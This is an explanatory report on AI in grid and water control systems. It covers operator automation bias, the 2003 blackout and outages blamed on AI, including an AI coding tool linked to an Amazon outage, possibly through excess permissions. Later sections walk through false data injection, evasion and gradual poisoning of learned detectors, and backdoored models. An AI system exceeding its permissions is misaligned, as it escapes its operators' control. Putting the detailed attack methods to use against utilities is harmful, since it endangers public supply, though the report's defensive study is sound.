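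In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested how people respond when a computer aid misses an event or gives wrong advice. In a simulated cockpit, 80 students watched gauges while doing other tasks, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, against 97 per cent for those with only the gauges. When the aid gave wrong advice, its users followed it about 65 per cent of the time, although the gauges contradicted it.

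According to the research reviewed in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, both experts and novices are more likely to relax their monitoring when a system is highly reliable. In one experiment in that review, people caught more of the automation's failures when it failed more often, but still fewer than people who did the whole task by hand.

The 65 per cent in the cockpit experiment is a poor estimate for a trained operator at a familiar desk. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the positive results came from online workers who earned money by finishing quickly and had no stake in the task, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence was much weaker or absent when experts did a task from their own work. *What is Human in Judgment?*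 (2026) also found fairly low rates when it compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public. Participants identified an object, saw a recommendation and could then change their answer. One group switched to a wrong recommendation 143 times (9.0 per cent) and the other 20 times (3.9 per cent).

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with help from an AI system. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when a correction took extra work, and when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. Checking an AI system's advice about a power grid takes a lot of work, and there may be a deadline, so operators may also leave mistakes uncorrected.

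Very little evidence comes from actual control rooms. Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022), in *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, tested a neural-network adviser in a replica control room at a US national laboratory. The adviser suggested how to protect a simulated 118-bus grid against the loss of a line or transformer. The manual gave operators 15 minutes to correct the most serious low voltages. The study's one participant solved seven scenarios with and without the adviser over three part-days. A chest strap recorded the variation in time between heartbeats, which falls as mental workload rises.

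In three of the seven scenarios, the measurements consistently pointed to a higher workload with the adviser, and in a fourth, some of them did. One scenario showed the reverse, one was mixed, and one yielded too little data to analyse. This was a pilot with a single participant and an early prototype, so it proves nothing about operators in general. It does suggest why an adviser may not save effort: the operator still has to solve the problem and must also evaluate a recommendation.

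### Losing the skill to take over

Operators who follow good advice from an AI for years get less practice working without it. CISA warns that they may lose the manual skills they need when the AI fails. Walton (2026) reported in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* that New York regulators raised a similar concern about the state's utilities in September 2026. In a water works, the skill might be using jar tests to set chemical doses, which a newly hired operator may never have done under pressure.

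Measurements of this loss of skill are scarce in OT, but medicine has some. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before its introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain part of the drop. If the effect is real, it appeared within months among experienced specialists.

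### The blackout of August 2003

The best-documented case of operators trusting a system that had stopped raising alarms involved no machine learning. On 14 August 2003, the alarm software in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working shortly after 2:14 p.m. A race condition, a programming error in which two processes access the same data at the same moment, had sent the program into an endless loop. The software didn't warn operators that it had stopped, so they couldn't distinguish the failure from a period with no problems to report.

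The server that ran the program failed at 2:41, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. Technicians restarted the servers but did not check with the operators that the alarms were working. Between 3:05 and 3:41, three high-voltage lines touched trees and switched off, though each was carrying less than its rated load. The operators heard no alarm. Other companies phoned about strange readings, but FirstEnergy's staff mostly discounted the calls because their own system seemed normal.

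The regional coordinator might have caught the problem, but its state estimation software, which calculates the condition of a whole grid from a limited set of imperfect measurements, was out of action for much of the afternoon. An analyst had turned off its automatic runs to fix an error and forgotten to turn them back on. At 4:05 another major line in Ohio switched off, and within minutes the failures spread across the north-eastern United States and Ontario, cutting power to about 50 million people.

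The joint US-Canadian investigation also blamed untrimmed trees and FirstEnergy's poor understanding of its own grid, so the alarm failure was one cause among several. The alarm failure is a useful precedent because an anomaly detector can fail in the same way. If its data feed freezes or drift has made it insensitive, it produces no alarms, and the operators see what they would see if nothing were wrong. A simple defence is to send the detector a test fault at regular intervals and check that an alarm appears.

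People were injured on 13 November 2026 when a faulty dosing system at a hotel near Cologne put far too much chlorine into the swimming pool. *Last week's Microsoft Outlook outage...* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the pool's safety system emailed its warning during a worldwide Microsoft outage, and staff never received it. Again, nothing in the account suggests that machine learning was involved.

### Has an AI component caused an outage?

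No official investigation published by early December 2026 appears to have attributed an electricity, water or gas outage to a machine-learning component in OT. AI CERTs, which sells AI training and certificates, also reports no public case of an AI agent issuing destructive commands to a grid. It is a weak source, but its statement is consistent with the official investigations, which attribute blackouts to other causes such as equipment faults.

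This is only modest evidence of safety. Few learned components have enough control to cause an outage, so there have been few chances for one to happen. Investigators could also miss a model's part in an accident. If an operator entered a bad set point because an AI assistant suggested it, the report might list the cause only as "operator error".

The nearest cases are in office and cloud computing. OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), a machine-written entry in an incident database, links a 13-hour outage of an Amazon cost-management service to Kiro, an AI coding tool. Amazon blamed user error. Both explanations may be accurate if a person gave the tool more permissions than it should have had.

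In November 2026, a run of failures at Microsoft, the bank JPMorgan Chase and the US Federal Aviation Administration led to much wider suspicion of AI. The US homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said on television that he believed AI was responsible, citing an industry contact he would not name. In *The Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) contrasted this with the explanations from the three organisations, none of which blamed AI. Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase blamed software bugs, and Microsoft specifically ruled out AI agents.

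The FAA's case is the closest to OT. On 13 November it halted flights across the country after a flood of data destabilised old equipment, disrupting radar and radio at 17 of its 22 en-route control centres. The same day, the agency ruled out SMART, an AI system it had recently introduced, as the cause (Ryan, *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*, 2026). By 1 December the head of the FAA was blaming a badly installed router and a flaw in a fibre-optic line (MPR News, *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router*, 2026).

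AI may have contributed indirectly to some of that month's outages. Tangermann (2026), in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI...*, relays a *Washington Sun* report that bank executives and the National Security Agency gave Congress another explanation. They said AI models were finding so many security flaws that organisations rushed out patches faster than their systems could absorb them. If that is right, the failures came from hurried maintenance, not from a malfunctioning AI component. This still matters to OT owners, because their equipment tolerates hurried patching even less well.

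### Gartner's prediction

In a much-quoted forecast that contrasts with this record, the research company Gartner (2026) predicted in February 2026 that misconfigured AI in "cyber physical systems" would shut down national critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028. Gartner uses the term to cover OT, robots and similar technology. Its analyst Wam Voster suggested that the cause might be a well-intentioned engineer, a flawed update script or a misplaced decimal.

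Gartner supports this in its public announcement by arguing that modern models are so opaque that even their developers cannot always predict the effect of a small configuration change. It gives a hypothetical example in which a model misclassifies a change in demand as instability and disconnects whole regions. The announcement cites no past incident or data and gives no probability. Gartner offers its clients a longer report and also sells advice on this kind of risk.

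Gartner's example assumes that power networks already use AI to balance supply and demand in real time. In North America, as far as grid operators have described their systems, automatic generation control uses an explicit formula for this, and learned models mostly produce forecasts for people to read. For a model to black out a region by misreading demand, somebody would have to connect its output to the breakers and remove the checks in between. That could happen in some G20 country by 2028, but Gartner's announcement gives no evidence that any operator is about to do it. The misplaced decimal in the prediction is more believable because conventional control software is vulnerable to it too. An outage from that cause might therefore fulfil the prediction without showing much about AI.

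## How can false sensor data deceive the software that runs a grid or a water plant?

Control software acts on sensor readings, so an intruder can manipulate it by changing the readings, without touching the software. Engineers call this false data injection, and it can mislead human operators as well as programs. The basic technique uses ordinary algebra rather than AI to get past a check that grid operators adopted long before machine learning reached their control rooms. Researchers later proposed machine-learning anomaly detectors as a second check, then found ways to deceive those too, in some cases by using machine learning.

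### How a control centre checks its meters

State estimation software combines a grid's imperfect meter readings into one consistent picture. In its simplified linear form, the model is

z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of meter readings and e the list of meter errors. The state x usually consists of voltage angles, which describe how far the alternating voltage at each point runs ahead of or behind a reference. Power flows from points that are ahead to points that are behind. H is a table of numbers, with one row per meter, used to calculate what each meter should read in a given state. Its values depend on which lines are in service and on their electrical properties.

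A grid has more meters than state variables, so the software can check the readings against each other. It looks for the state that fits them best, meaning the smallest weighted sum of squared gaps between the actual readings and those the state would produce. The solution is

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

where W gives more weight to more accurate meters. The gaps that remain, z − Hx̂, are the residual. If its overall size passes a threshold, the software reports bad data, and a common next step is to remove the meter with the largest gap and calculate again. This works well for a single broken meter, whose reading disagrees with the others.

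A toy grid shows where it stops working. The angles at two substations, x₁ and x₂, have true values of 0.10 and 0.04. Three meters measure x₁, x₂ and x₁ − x₂, so the rows of H are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1). The third is in effect a power meter on the line between the substations, because the flow is proportional to the difference in angle. If 0.01 corresponds to 10 MW, the line carries 60 MW. For simplicity, the meters are equally accurate and have no error at this moment.

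| | Readings | Estimated state | Size of residual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No tampering | 0.10, 0.04, 0.06 | 0.10, 0.04 | 0 |
| 0.03 added to the first meter | 0.13, 0.04, 0.06 | 0.12, 0.05 | 0.017 |
| 0.03 added to the first and third | 0.13, 0.04, 0.09 | 0.13, 0.04 | 0 |

If the attacker changes only the first meter, the readings are inconsistent, because 0.13 minus 0.04 is 0.09, not 0.06. The best fit leaves a gap of 0.01 at each meter, so the residual is √(3 × 0.01²), or about 0.017. If the meters have a typical error of 0.005, unaltered readings give a residual above 0.01 only about one time in twenty, so a threshold of 0.01 would detect this change.

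When the attacker changes the first and third meters together, the readings agree perfectly but describe a plausible state that the grid is not in. The operator sees 90 MW on a line that carries 60. If the line's limit is 80 MW, the operator may pay a power station to reduce its output for no reason. Subtracting 0.03 from the same two meters would instead make a line carrying 90 MW appear to carry 60, which hides an overload.

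### The 2009 result and what it assumes

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that this works on a grid of any size, as long as the linear model holds. The attacker chooses the error c to plant in the estimated state and adds a = Hc to the readings. The estimate then moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the new residual is

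(z + a) − H(x̂ + c) = (z − Hx̂) + (a − Hc) = z − Hx̂

This residual is exactly the same as it would have been without the attack, so a stricter threshold does not help. In the toy grid, c is (0.03, 0) and Hc is (0.03, 0, 0.03).

An attacker needs to falsify readings from only a few meters, because each state variable affects only the meters near it. On a standard test grid with 300 buses and 1,122 meters, falsifying readings from 10 meters was enough in most cases to plant a chosen error in one variable.

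The proof assumes that the attacker knows H and can alter the right meters, or their readings on the way to the control centre. In the longer version of the paper, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) explain why this is difficult. The layout of a grid changes often, through planned maintenance and unexpected failures, and normally only the control centre has the current version. Many meters are in guarded substations. Experienced operators may notice something odd, and on a large grid the linear model is only an approximation, which may limit the attack's effect. But the attack does not have to be perfect. The paper also covers attackers who hide within the error that the software normally tolerates. In the toy grid, adding 0.01 to the first meter alone gives a residual of about 0.006, which is under the threshold, but still shifts the estimate of x₁ by about 0.007.

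The same algebra shows that securing some of the meters limits what an attacker can falsify. If the operator secures the third meter in the toy grid, the attacker can still raise both angles by the same amount, but can no longer falsify the flow on the line. If the operator secures any two of the three meters, the attacker cannot make any undetectable change.

### Forgeries learned from old readings

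Newer work tries to remove the attacker's need to know H. The attacker trains a neural network on past readings until it can produce realistic new ones, then sends those to the control centre in place of the true readings. *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* (Liu, Wu and Liu, 2026) tested three such attacks on simulated grids of 14 and 118 buses, using the full nonlinear equations. The attacker had historical readings and could replace the data flowing from the substations, but did not know the grid's layout or the properties of its lines. The conventional residual test detected at most 5 per cent of the forgeries.

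The same experiments also found that the forgeries fit too well. A real reading contains random meter error that a network cannot predict from its inputs, so a network trained to minimise its average error learns to leave most of it out. Suppose a grid has 200 more readings than state variables. The weighted sum of squared gaps for genuine readings will then be around 200, and between about 150 and 255 in 99 cases out of 100. Forged readings with half the normal noise would score about 50. The usual test flags only scores that are too high, so it misses them. Liu, Wu and Liu added a lower limit, and the two-sided test detected up to 99 per cent of the forgeries with about as many false alarms as before.

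This defence needs little extra computation, since it uses numbers that the control centre already calculates. But the team did not test it against attackers who know about the lower limit, and such attackers would presumably try adding artificial noise. The test also cannot detect the 2009 attack, which adds a fixed amount to real readings and so keeps their noise.

Researchers are still studying attackers who have only partial knowledge of the system. *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (2026) builds physical constraints into the neural network that generates the false readings.

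### Learned detectors, and why evading them is harder than fooling an image classifier

False readings that pass the residual test may still describe a state that is physically possible but unlike anything the grid has done at, say, three in the morning in July. This is the argument for adding a learned anomaly detector, which compares readings with past behaviour as well as with each other.

The detector then becomes a target itself. In an evasion attack, an attacker changes a model's inputs while it is in use so that it gives a wrong answer. In the classic examples, from image recognition, an attacker can change every pixel slightly and make a classifier mislabel a picture that looks unchanged to a person. Poisoning happens before the model goes into use, when an attacker corrupts the data it learns from.

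An attacker has much less freedom to falsify sensor readings than to alter the pixels of a photograph, because physical laws link the readings to one another. The flow into a tank, the flow out and the change in its level have to add up, and each reading has to follow plausibly from earlier ones. An intruder may control only one of several pumping stations, and has to calculate each false value before the next reading is due. The false values must also still serve the purpose of the attack, such as hiding an overload, which is impossible if the detector accepts only readings that show the overload.

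In *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems*, a task force of the engineering society IEEE (Zografopoulos, Largman and colleagues, 2026) tested a standard image-fooling technique on an image classifier and on a detector of false power-grid data. Its success against the classifier rose quickly while the picture barely changed, but its success against the grid detector stayed low. Larger changes to the grid data set off the residual test's alarm before they fooled the detector often enough to be useful to an attacker.

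Researchers have since designed attacks that satisfy both checks at once. According to the task force, the more often such an attack succeeds, the less of the original false data injection tends to remain.

Defenders can also replace a single detector with a changing pool of them, since false data tailored to one model often fails against another. *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor, 2025) reports that, in simulation, such a pool detected these attacks with up to 94.2 per cent accuracy. Accuracy passed 99 per cent when the simulated operator also varied the electrical properties of the grid, which makes the attacker's copy of H out of date.

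### The water testbeds

Most evasion research on water systems uses the SWaT, WADI and BATADAL datasets. SWaT comes from a small working treatment plant at a university in Singapore. The plant produces about five gallons (19 litres) of water a minute in six stages. *SRLR* (2025) describes the SWaT dataset as covering 51 sensors and actuators over seven days of normal operation and four days of attacks. WADI comes from a small distribution network at the same university, with raised reservoirs and consumer tanks. BATADAL comes from a simulated town network created for a competition in 2016 and 2017.

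Detection on these datasets is imperfect even when nobody tries to evade it. *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) reports F1 scores of 0.832 on SWaT and 0.615 on WADI. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are real, and a perfect score is 1. Three of WADI's attacks change readings by less than the normal noise, so they are hard for almost any detector to catch.

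A poorly set threshold can make a detector raise many false alarms even when it can tell attacks from normal operation. In *Where Does Detection Fail?* (2026), two detectors scored attacks on SWaT clearly higher than normal operation, yet flagged about 80 per cent of normal moments at the threshold set during training. A threshold that adjusted to recent data cut this to 3.3 per cent for one detector, which still caught 71.1 per cent of attack moments. Attacks also make up about 12 per cent of SWaT's test data, far more than a working plant would normally see, so the share of alarms that are real is higher in these tests than it would be in practice.

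*Baiting AI* (Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues, 2026) describes the most realistic recent test, on a physical plant that mixes liquids from two tanks in a third, with an industrial PLC and five neural-network detectors. The attacker delayed messages between the PLC and the field equipment without changing the values, so that valves and pumps worked at slightly wrong moments, wore out faster and made a worse mixture. Two reinforcement-learning agents chose when to act, which messages to delay and for how long. The team trained the agents in a simulator before trying them on the plant.

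Recall, the share of attack moments that a detector flags, depended heavily on what the attacker knew:

| Attack | Recall of the five detectors |
| --- | --- |
| Random delays, no attempt to hide | 84–99% |
| Learned attack, no knowledge of the detectors | about 70% |
| Learned slow attack, partial knowledge | 28–37% |
| Learned attack, full knowledge | under 0.3% |

The 70 per cent in the second row overstates the detectors' performance, because only about half of their alarms were real by then. The damage was modest, though. In tuning runs, the team's chosen setting made the equipment cycle about 8 per cent more often and cut output by about 4 per cent. Pasikhani and colleagues expect the method to suit slow processes such as blending and dosing. In fast safety or motion control, a delay of a few milliseconds could be noticeable. They left out detectors that check physical relationships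 directly.

*Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the relationships among sensors matter when an attacker has complete access to neural-network classifiers trained on SWaT and WADI. An attempt counted as a success only if it changed the classifier's answer and preserved a relationship among the sensors that held in normal data. A standard method that ignored the relationship succeeded 32.8 per cent of the time on SWaT and 1.0 per cent on WADI. A method designed to preserve it succeeded 91.2 per cent of the time on SWaT and 25.6 per cent on WADI.

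These attacks were tailored to one set of readings. The team also looked for a single change that would work on readings the attacker had not seen, which is closer to what a hurried intruder would need. The method that ignored the relationship never succeeded, while the team's method succeeded in 49.6 per cent of cases on SWaT and 12.2 per cent on WADI. The test began with normal readings, so success meant causing a false alarm rather than hiding an attack. False alarms are still useful to an intruder because they wear down trust in the detector. The relationship was a statistical pattern extracted from the data, so the results are weaker evidence about detectors that enforce a physical law such as conservation of mass.

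The most detailed study of attacker access is *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2019). It tests attacks on a neural network that learns to reproduce normal sensor readings and raises an alarm when its copy differs too much from the original. One attacker knows the detector and adjusts the sensors whose readings it reproduces worst, one at a time, while another knows nothing about the detector but trains a second network to turn abnormal readings into normal-looking ones.

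| Dataset | Sensors the attacker reads and changes | Knows the detector? | Recall before | Recall after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BATADAL | All 43 | Yes | 60% | 14% |
| BATADAL | All 43 | No | 60% | 14% |
| BATADAL | Only those on one PLC | No | 60% | 39% |
| WADI | All 82 | Yes | 68% | 7% |
| WADI | All 82 | No | 68% | 31% |
| WADI | Reads all, changes those on one PLC | Yes | 68% | 12% |
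| WADI | Only those on one PLC | No | 68% | 45% |

Changing the readings from just four of WADI's 82 sensors cut recall to 12 per cent. The second network needed only 16 hours of recorded normal operation from WADI to cut recall to 24 per cent.

The simplest attack, replaying readings from an earlier day, reduced the detector's recall to zero on the BATADAL dataset when the attacker controlled every sensor. When the attacker could replay only some of the sensors, the old readings clashed with the live ones, and the detector raised more alarms than if the attacker had hidden nothing. Replay began to help the attacker only when it covered about 40 of the 43 sensors. This is probably the clearest evidence that the physical relationships between sensor readings protect a plant, and also that an attacker who models those relationships can get around them.

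Erba and colleagues then ran the detector on the real WADI plant and repeated five of the dataset's manipulations. The detector caught four of the five without concealment, but none with either method of concealment.

### What physical laws can and cannot catch

If attackers have to respect physics, defenders can build more physics into the detector. *Graph Attention Networks with Physical Constraints for Anomaly Detection* (2026) added conservation laws to a neural network and raised the F1 score on the BATADAL competition data from 0.946 to 0.979. The network also detected attacks about ten minutes sooner, after 1.44 hours on average instead of 1.61. These gains were measured on scripted attacks, and an attacker who adapts to the detector might erase some of the improvement.

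A check based on a physical law can detect false data only if the plant measures the quantities involved. At the hilltop tank, the PLC could compare the change in level with the flow in and out, but only if the outlet has a meter. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) looked for reliable physical relationships in the WADI data and found no usable water balance, because nobody meters what consumers take. The remaining relationships covered 3 of the 14 labelled attacks. Real towns often lack this metering too, so an extra flow meter may improve security more than a better model.

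An attacker who controls communication in both directions between the controller and the plant can use a model of the plant to fake physically plausible readings. Mattos, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants*, simulated this for fluoride dosing, using a model of a Malaysian plant in which a change in dose starts to show at the outlet after 27 minutes. The attacker adds to the dosing command, predicts the effect and subtracts it from the reading sent back to the controller. If the prediction is exact, the controller receives the same readings as it would without the attack.

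If the extra dose raises fluoride by 0.50 milligrams per litre and the attacker predicts 0.45, the remaining 0.05 still shows in the readings. Whether anyone notices depends on how noisy the readings normally are. Mattos and colleagues found that noise and the accuracy of the attacker's model both affect how well the attack stays hidden. Their attack needs no machine learning, and it deceives an ordinary controller with fixed rules as easily as a learned one.

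Training a detector on evasive examples can also help. *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2025) added 112,480 artificial examples to 410,400 normal records from SWaT and reported better detection of the dataset's real attacks. However, *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) reviewed recent work and found only one detector with a mathematical guarantee against evasion, which concerned similarity in timing rather than a physical law.

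### Forecasters and learned controllers

Most research has focused on detectors, and there is much less evidence about other learned components, such as demand forecasters. Suppose a forecaster has learned that demand in a cold region rises by 300 MW for every degree the temperature falls. An attacker who makes the weather feed read 2 degrees too warm would lower the forecast by 600 MW. Spreading smaller changes over many inputs might have the same effect and be harder to notice.

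Zografopoulos and colleagues say only in general terms that the likely consequences are wrong generation schedules and wrong reserves. PJM's forecast during Winter Storm Elliott was wrong by far more without any attacker. Operators also see actual demand within minutes and can correct the schedule. An attacker's advantage would be the ability to choose when the error occurs, such as on an evening when reserves are already short.

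A reinforcement-learning controller is a more worrying target because its mistakes change the plant, and the changed plant then produces the next readings. Pasikhani and colleagues describe earlier attacks on such controllers in general. Some use a prediction of the controller's behaviour to lead it step by step into a harmful state. Others interfere only at moments when the choice of action matters most, which the attacker can estimate with

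c(s) = highest probability of any action in state s − lowest probability of any action in state s

A learned controller for the water tank can either run the pump or leave it off. At a level of 4 metres, it might choose "run" with a probability of 55 per cent, so c is 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10, and a false reading would hardly matter. At 3.1 metres, it might choose "run" with a probability of 98 per cent, so c is 0.96. A false reading of 4.9 metres could then make it leave the pump off and let the tank run dry. The PLC's fixed limits of 3 and 5 metres would prevent this only if the PLC checked them against a reading from a different sensor.

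Little is known about how well such attacks would work on a real plant or grid. The high scores in the grid-control competitions do not show this, because the simulated attacker in the 2026 rules disconnects lines and does not falsify readings.

### Do these studies assume too much?

Most of these attackers arguably already have enough access to cause damage more directly. Someone who can rewrite the readings from a substation may well be able to open its breakers, which is quicker and needs no mathematics. The most alarming figures, such as detector recall under 0.3 per cent, come from attackers who know everything about the detector, and most of the grid results come from simulations.

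However, attackers need less access than they did in 2009. The original attack required the current H. The forgeries of 2026 required past readings, and the WADI experiment needed 16 hours of them. Zografopoulos and colleagues add that a grid's monitoring runs continuously for years, so an intruder who stays hidden has plenty of time to learn from it. Results from the mixing plant and the live WADI test also show that the methods can work outside a simulator.

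Unlike direct sabotage alone, concealment also delays the people who would otherwise step in, because operators who see normal readings have no reason to switch to manual control. Mattos and colleagues collected 30 publicly known cyberattacks on water facilities over 11 years and found that none had contaminated the supply, largely because operators could make that switch.

These replies answer only part of the objection. Past readings are normally stored inside the network, so an attacker has to break in before using them. In the live WADI test, the team itself fed the false values to the detector, so the test did not show that an intruder could have inserted them. Causing physical harm is also difficult. Umer, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Attack Pattern Mining to Discover Hidden Threats to Industrial Control Systems*, recall that some attacks researchers designed by hand for SWaT had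 no effect, although the researchers had full access to the plant, which is much smaller than a city's.

The experiments are good evidence against relying on a learned detector as the only check on an intruder who is already inside the system. They provide little evidence about how often such an intruder would try to deceive the detector, or how long the deception would last with experienced staff on duty. A more informative test would limit the attacker to the access available from one compromised pumping station and have a trained crew monitor the screens, with a telephone and someone who can go and look at the tank.

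## Can training data, suppliers or language-model agents be the way in?

An evasion attack requires an intruder who can change readings while the detector is running. An attacker can also interfere earlier, by corrupting a model's training data or by tampering with the model itself before it reaches the plant. Language-model agents add a route that may need no access to the control network, because the agents act on text that outsiders can write.

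### Teaching a detector to accept abnormal readings

Poisoning takes advantage of routine maintenance. Engineers retrain anomaly detectors because conditions in a plant change over time, and the new training data comes from the plant itself. Suppose the detector at the hilltop tank was trained only on levels between 3 and 5 metres, and raises an alarm when a reading is more than 0.15 metres outside the range in its training data. Each week it adds the latest readings to that data, except any that set off an alarm. An intruder who controls the level sensor wants to report 1.5 metres when the tank is full, so that the PLC keeps pumping and the tank overflows, but on the first day that reading would trigger the alarm.

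The intruder therefore starts with a lowest reading of 2.85 metres. No alarm sounds, so the retrained detector treats 2.85 as normal and will accept 2.70 the following week. At 0.15 metres a week, the intruder can report 1.5 metres in the tenth week without an alarm. Leaving out the suspicious readings slowed the attack but did not stop it. With a tolerance of 0.05 metres, the attack would take 30 weeks, which gives staff more chances to notice that the level on the screen doesn't match the level in the tank.

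*Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) described gradual poisoning under this retraining rule. Later that year, *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, by Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, tested it on seven simulated attacks based on SWaT, the Singapore water-treatment dataset. In each, a false level reading would make the PLC overflow or drain a tank. The attacker controlled one sensor and knew everything about the detector, a neural network, including when it retrained. The team also varied how many consecutive readings the detector examined together, from 2 to 30, which made 28 combinations with the seven attacks.

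A simple method that moved the false readings step by step towards the target succeeded in 25 of the 28 cases, using between 1 and 39 batches of poisoned data. A more elaborate method, which calculated how each batch would change the network, succeeded in 20. Longer sequences and stricter thresholds made poisoning harder, and on SWaT Kravchik and colleagues could cut the threshold to a quarter of its usual value without causing false alarms. Each detector watched only three or four sensors, so the attacker had few physical relationships to preserve. The team also notes that a slow attack may fail because the plant's own drift undoes the poisoning or because an operator notices.

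### Contaminated archives

Some utilities train a detector once, on an archive of old readings. An intruder might alter that archive, but it can also be contaminated by accident. If nobody notices an attack, or someone records its start time wrongly, staff may label the attack's readings as normal.

In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (August 2026), Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues measured how contaminated training data affected 11 detectors trained on normal SWaT data. They contaminated the data in three ways: adding random attack readings labelled as normal, adding the attack readings closest to the average normal one, or adding slight noise to normal readings. The contamination equalled 1, 3, 5 or 10 per cent of the clean training data. One per cent is about 2,800 readings, or 46 minutes at one reading per second. The table gives each detector's F1 score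 after clean training and its largest drop across all kinds and amounts of contamination.

| Detector | What it checks | Clean F1 | Largest loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM autoencoder | How well a neural network reproduces 30 readings in a row | 0.881 | 0.442 |
| Local outlier factor | How crowded the reading's neighbourhood is | 0.876 | 0.660 |
| Angle-based | The angles to nearby readings | 0.874 | 0.674 |
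| Autoencoder | How well a neural network reproduces one reading | 0.867 | 0.302 |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the fifth-closest training reading | 0.848 | 0.648 |
| One-class SVM | Whether it lies inside a boundary around normal data | 0.814 | 0.068 |
| Principal components (PCA) | Whether it fits the main patterns among the sensors | 0.813 | 0.045 |
| Histogram | How rare each sensor's value is | 0.771 | 0.007 |
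| Cluster-based | Distance to large groups of readings | 0.754 | 0.182 |
| Isolation forest | How quickly random splits separate it from the rest | 0.733 | 0.000 |
| Robust covariance | Distance from a trimmed average | 0.726 | 0.126 |

The detectors that did best on clean data were generally the most fragile. With 1 per cent random attack readings in the archive, the nearest-neighbours detector's score fell from 0.848 to 0.335. It measures how unusual a reading is by its distance to the fifth-closest example, so five seconds of an attack in the archive can make the next second look normal. PCA reduces the whole archive to a few broad patterns, which a small number of odd readings barely change. Noise had little effect on any detector, though the team tested only one noise level.

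The experiment probably overstates the damage from an unfamiliar attack. For most detectors, the team divided the data at random, so an injected reading could come from the same attack as a test reading, perhaps one second apart. The test therefore resembles an attacker repeating an attack already in the archive. The experiment may also understate the damage in other ways, because the team set every alarm threshold using clean, labelled examples of attacks, which a real utility may not have, and did not try to design the most damaging contamination.

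PCA looks like a sensible choice for a utility that cannot be sure its archived data is clean. Its score never fell below about 0.77, while the LSTM autoencoder, the best detector on clean data, dropped to 0.44 with 1 per cent of random attack readings.

### From the supplier to the plant

A utility that buys a finished model depends on training data it may never see. For example, a vendor that sells a product for predicting pump failures trains its model on data from other customers' pumps, or adapts a model from another company. A vibration sensor at the pump station sends readings to the vendor's cloud service, the model calculates the risk of a breakdown, and the maintenance planner sees the result on a screen. The vendor installs a new version every few months.

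This arrangement gives outsiders some influence over the plant. Whoever trains the model chooses what it treats as normal, and whoever hosts it can read the incoming data and could change the model's answers. An update can alter the model's behaviour without changing anything on the screen, and engineers cannot review the change line by line as they could with a PLC program. If the same vendor serves many countries, a bad update can reach all of them.

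The connection is also a risk, because a link that carries readings out may also let commands in. CISA notes that some OT devices now have built-in AI that may need the internet to work. It also warns that if vendors are not open about their products, owners may not know that some functions connect to outside systems or change the usual engineering workflow.

Some data that leaves the site stays sensitive for years, including network diagrams, equipment lists and logic diagrams, according to CISA. Flow and voltage readings soon go out of date, which makes them seem less valuable, but a vendor's model trained on them may retain them in statistical form. The readings can also help an attacker directly, as the concealment experiments on WADI showed.

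A utility can avoid the outside connection by running the model on its own computer. It then keeps its data and decides when to install updates, but it still has to trust whoever trained the model.

### Why a parts list does not reveal hidden behaviour

CISA advises owners to ask vendors for a software bill of materials, which lists a product's components. If researchers find a flaw in a component, the utility can check the list to see whether it is affected. The list might identify a learned model by name, version and supplier, perhaps with a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The utility can use the fingerprint to confirm that it received the file the supplier released, but not to determine what the supplier, or an intruder in its offices, trained the model to do.

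Someone who controls a detector's training could teach it to report "normal" whenever a certain combination of readings occurs. Security researchers call this a backdoor, and the combination its trigger. In a PLC program, a rule such as "ignore high pressure on Sundays" would have to appear in the code, where an engineer could find it. But a neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The same rule could be spread across thousands of them, and no single weight would reveal it.

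Ordinary testing is unlikely to find a backdoor. Suppose the trigger requires three sensors to show particular values, and each sensor has 100 distinguishable values. One combination in a million (100³) sets it off, so testing 10,000 random combinations would have about a 1 per cent chance of including it. A test on the plant's own records might never trigger it, because an attacker would choose a combination that doesn't occur in normal operation.

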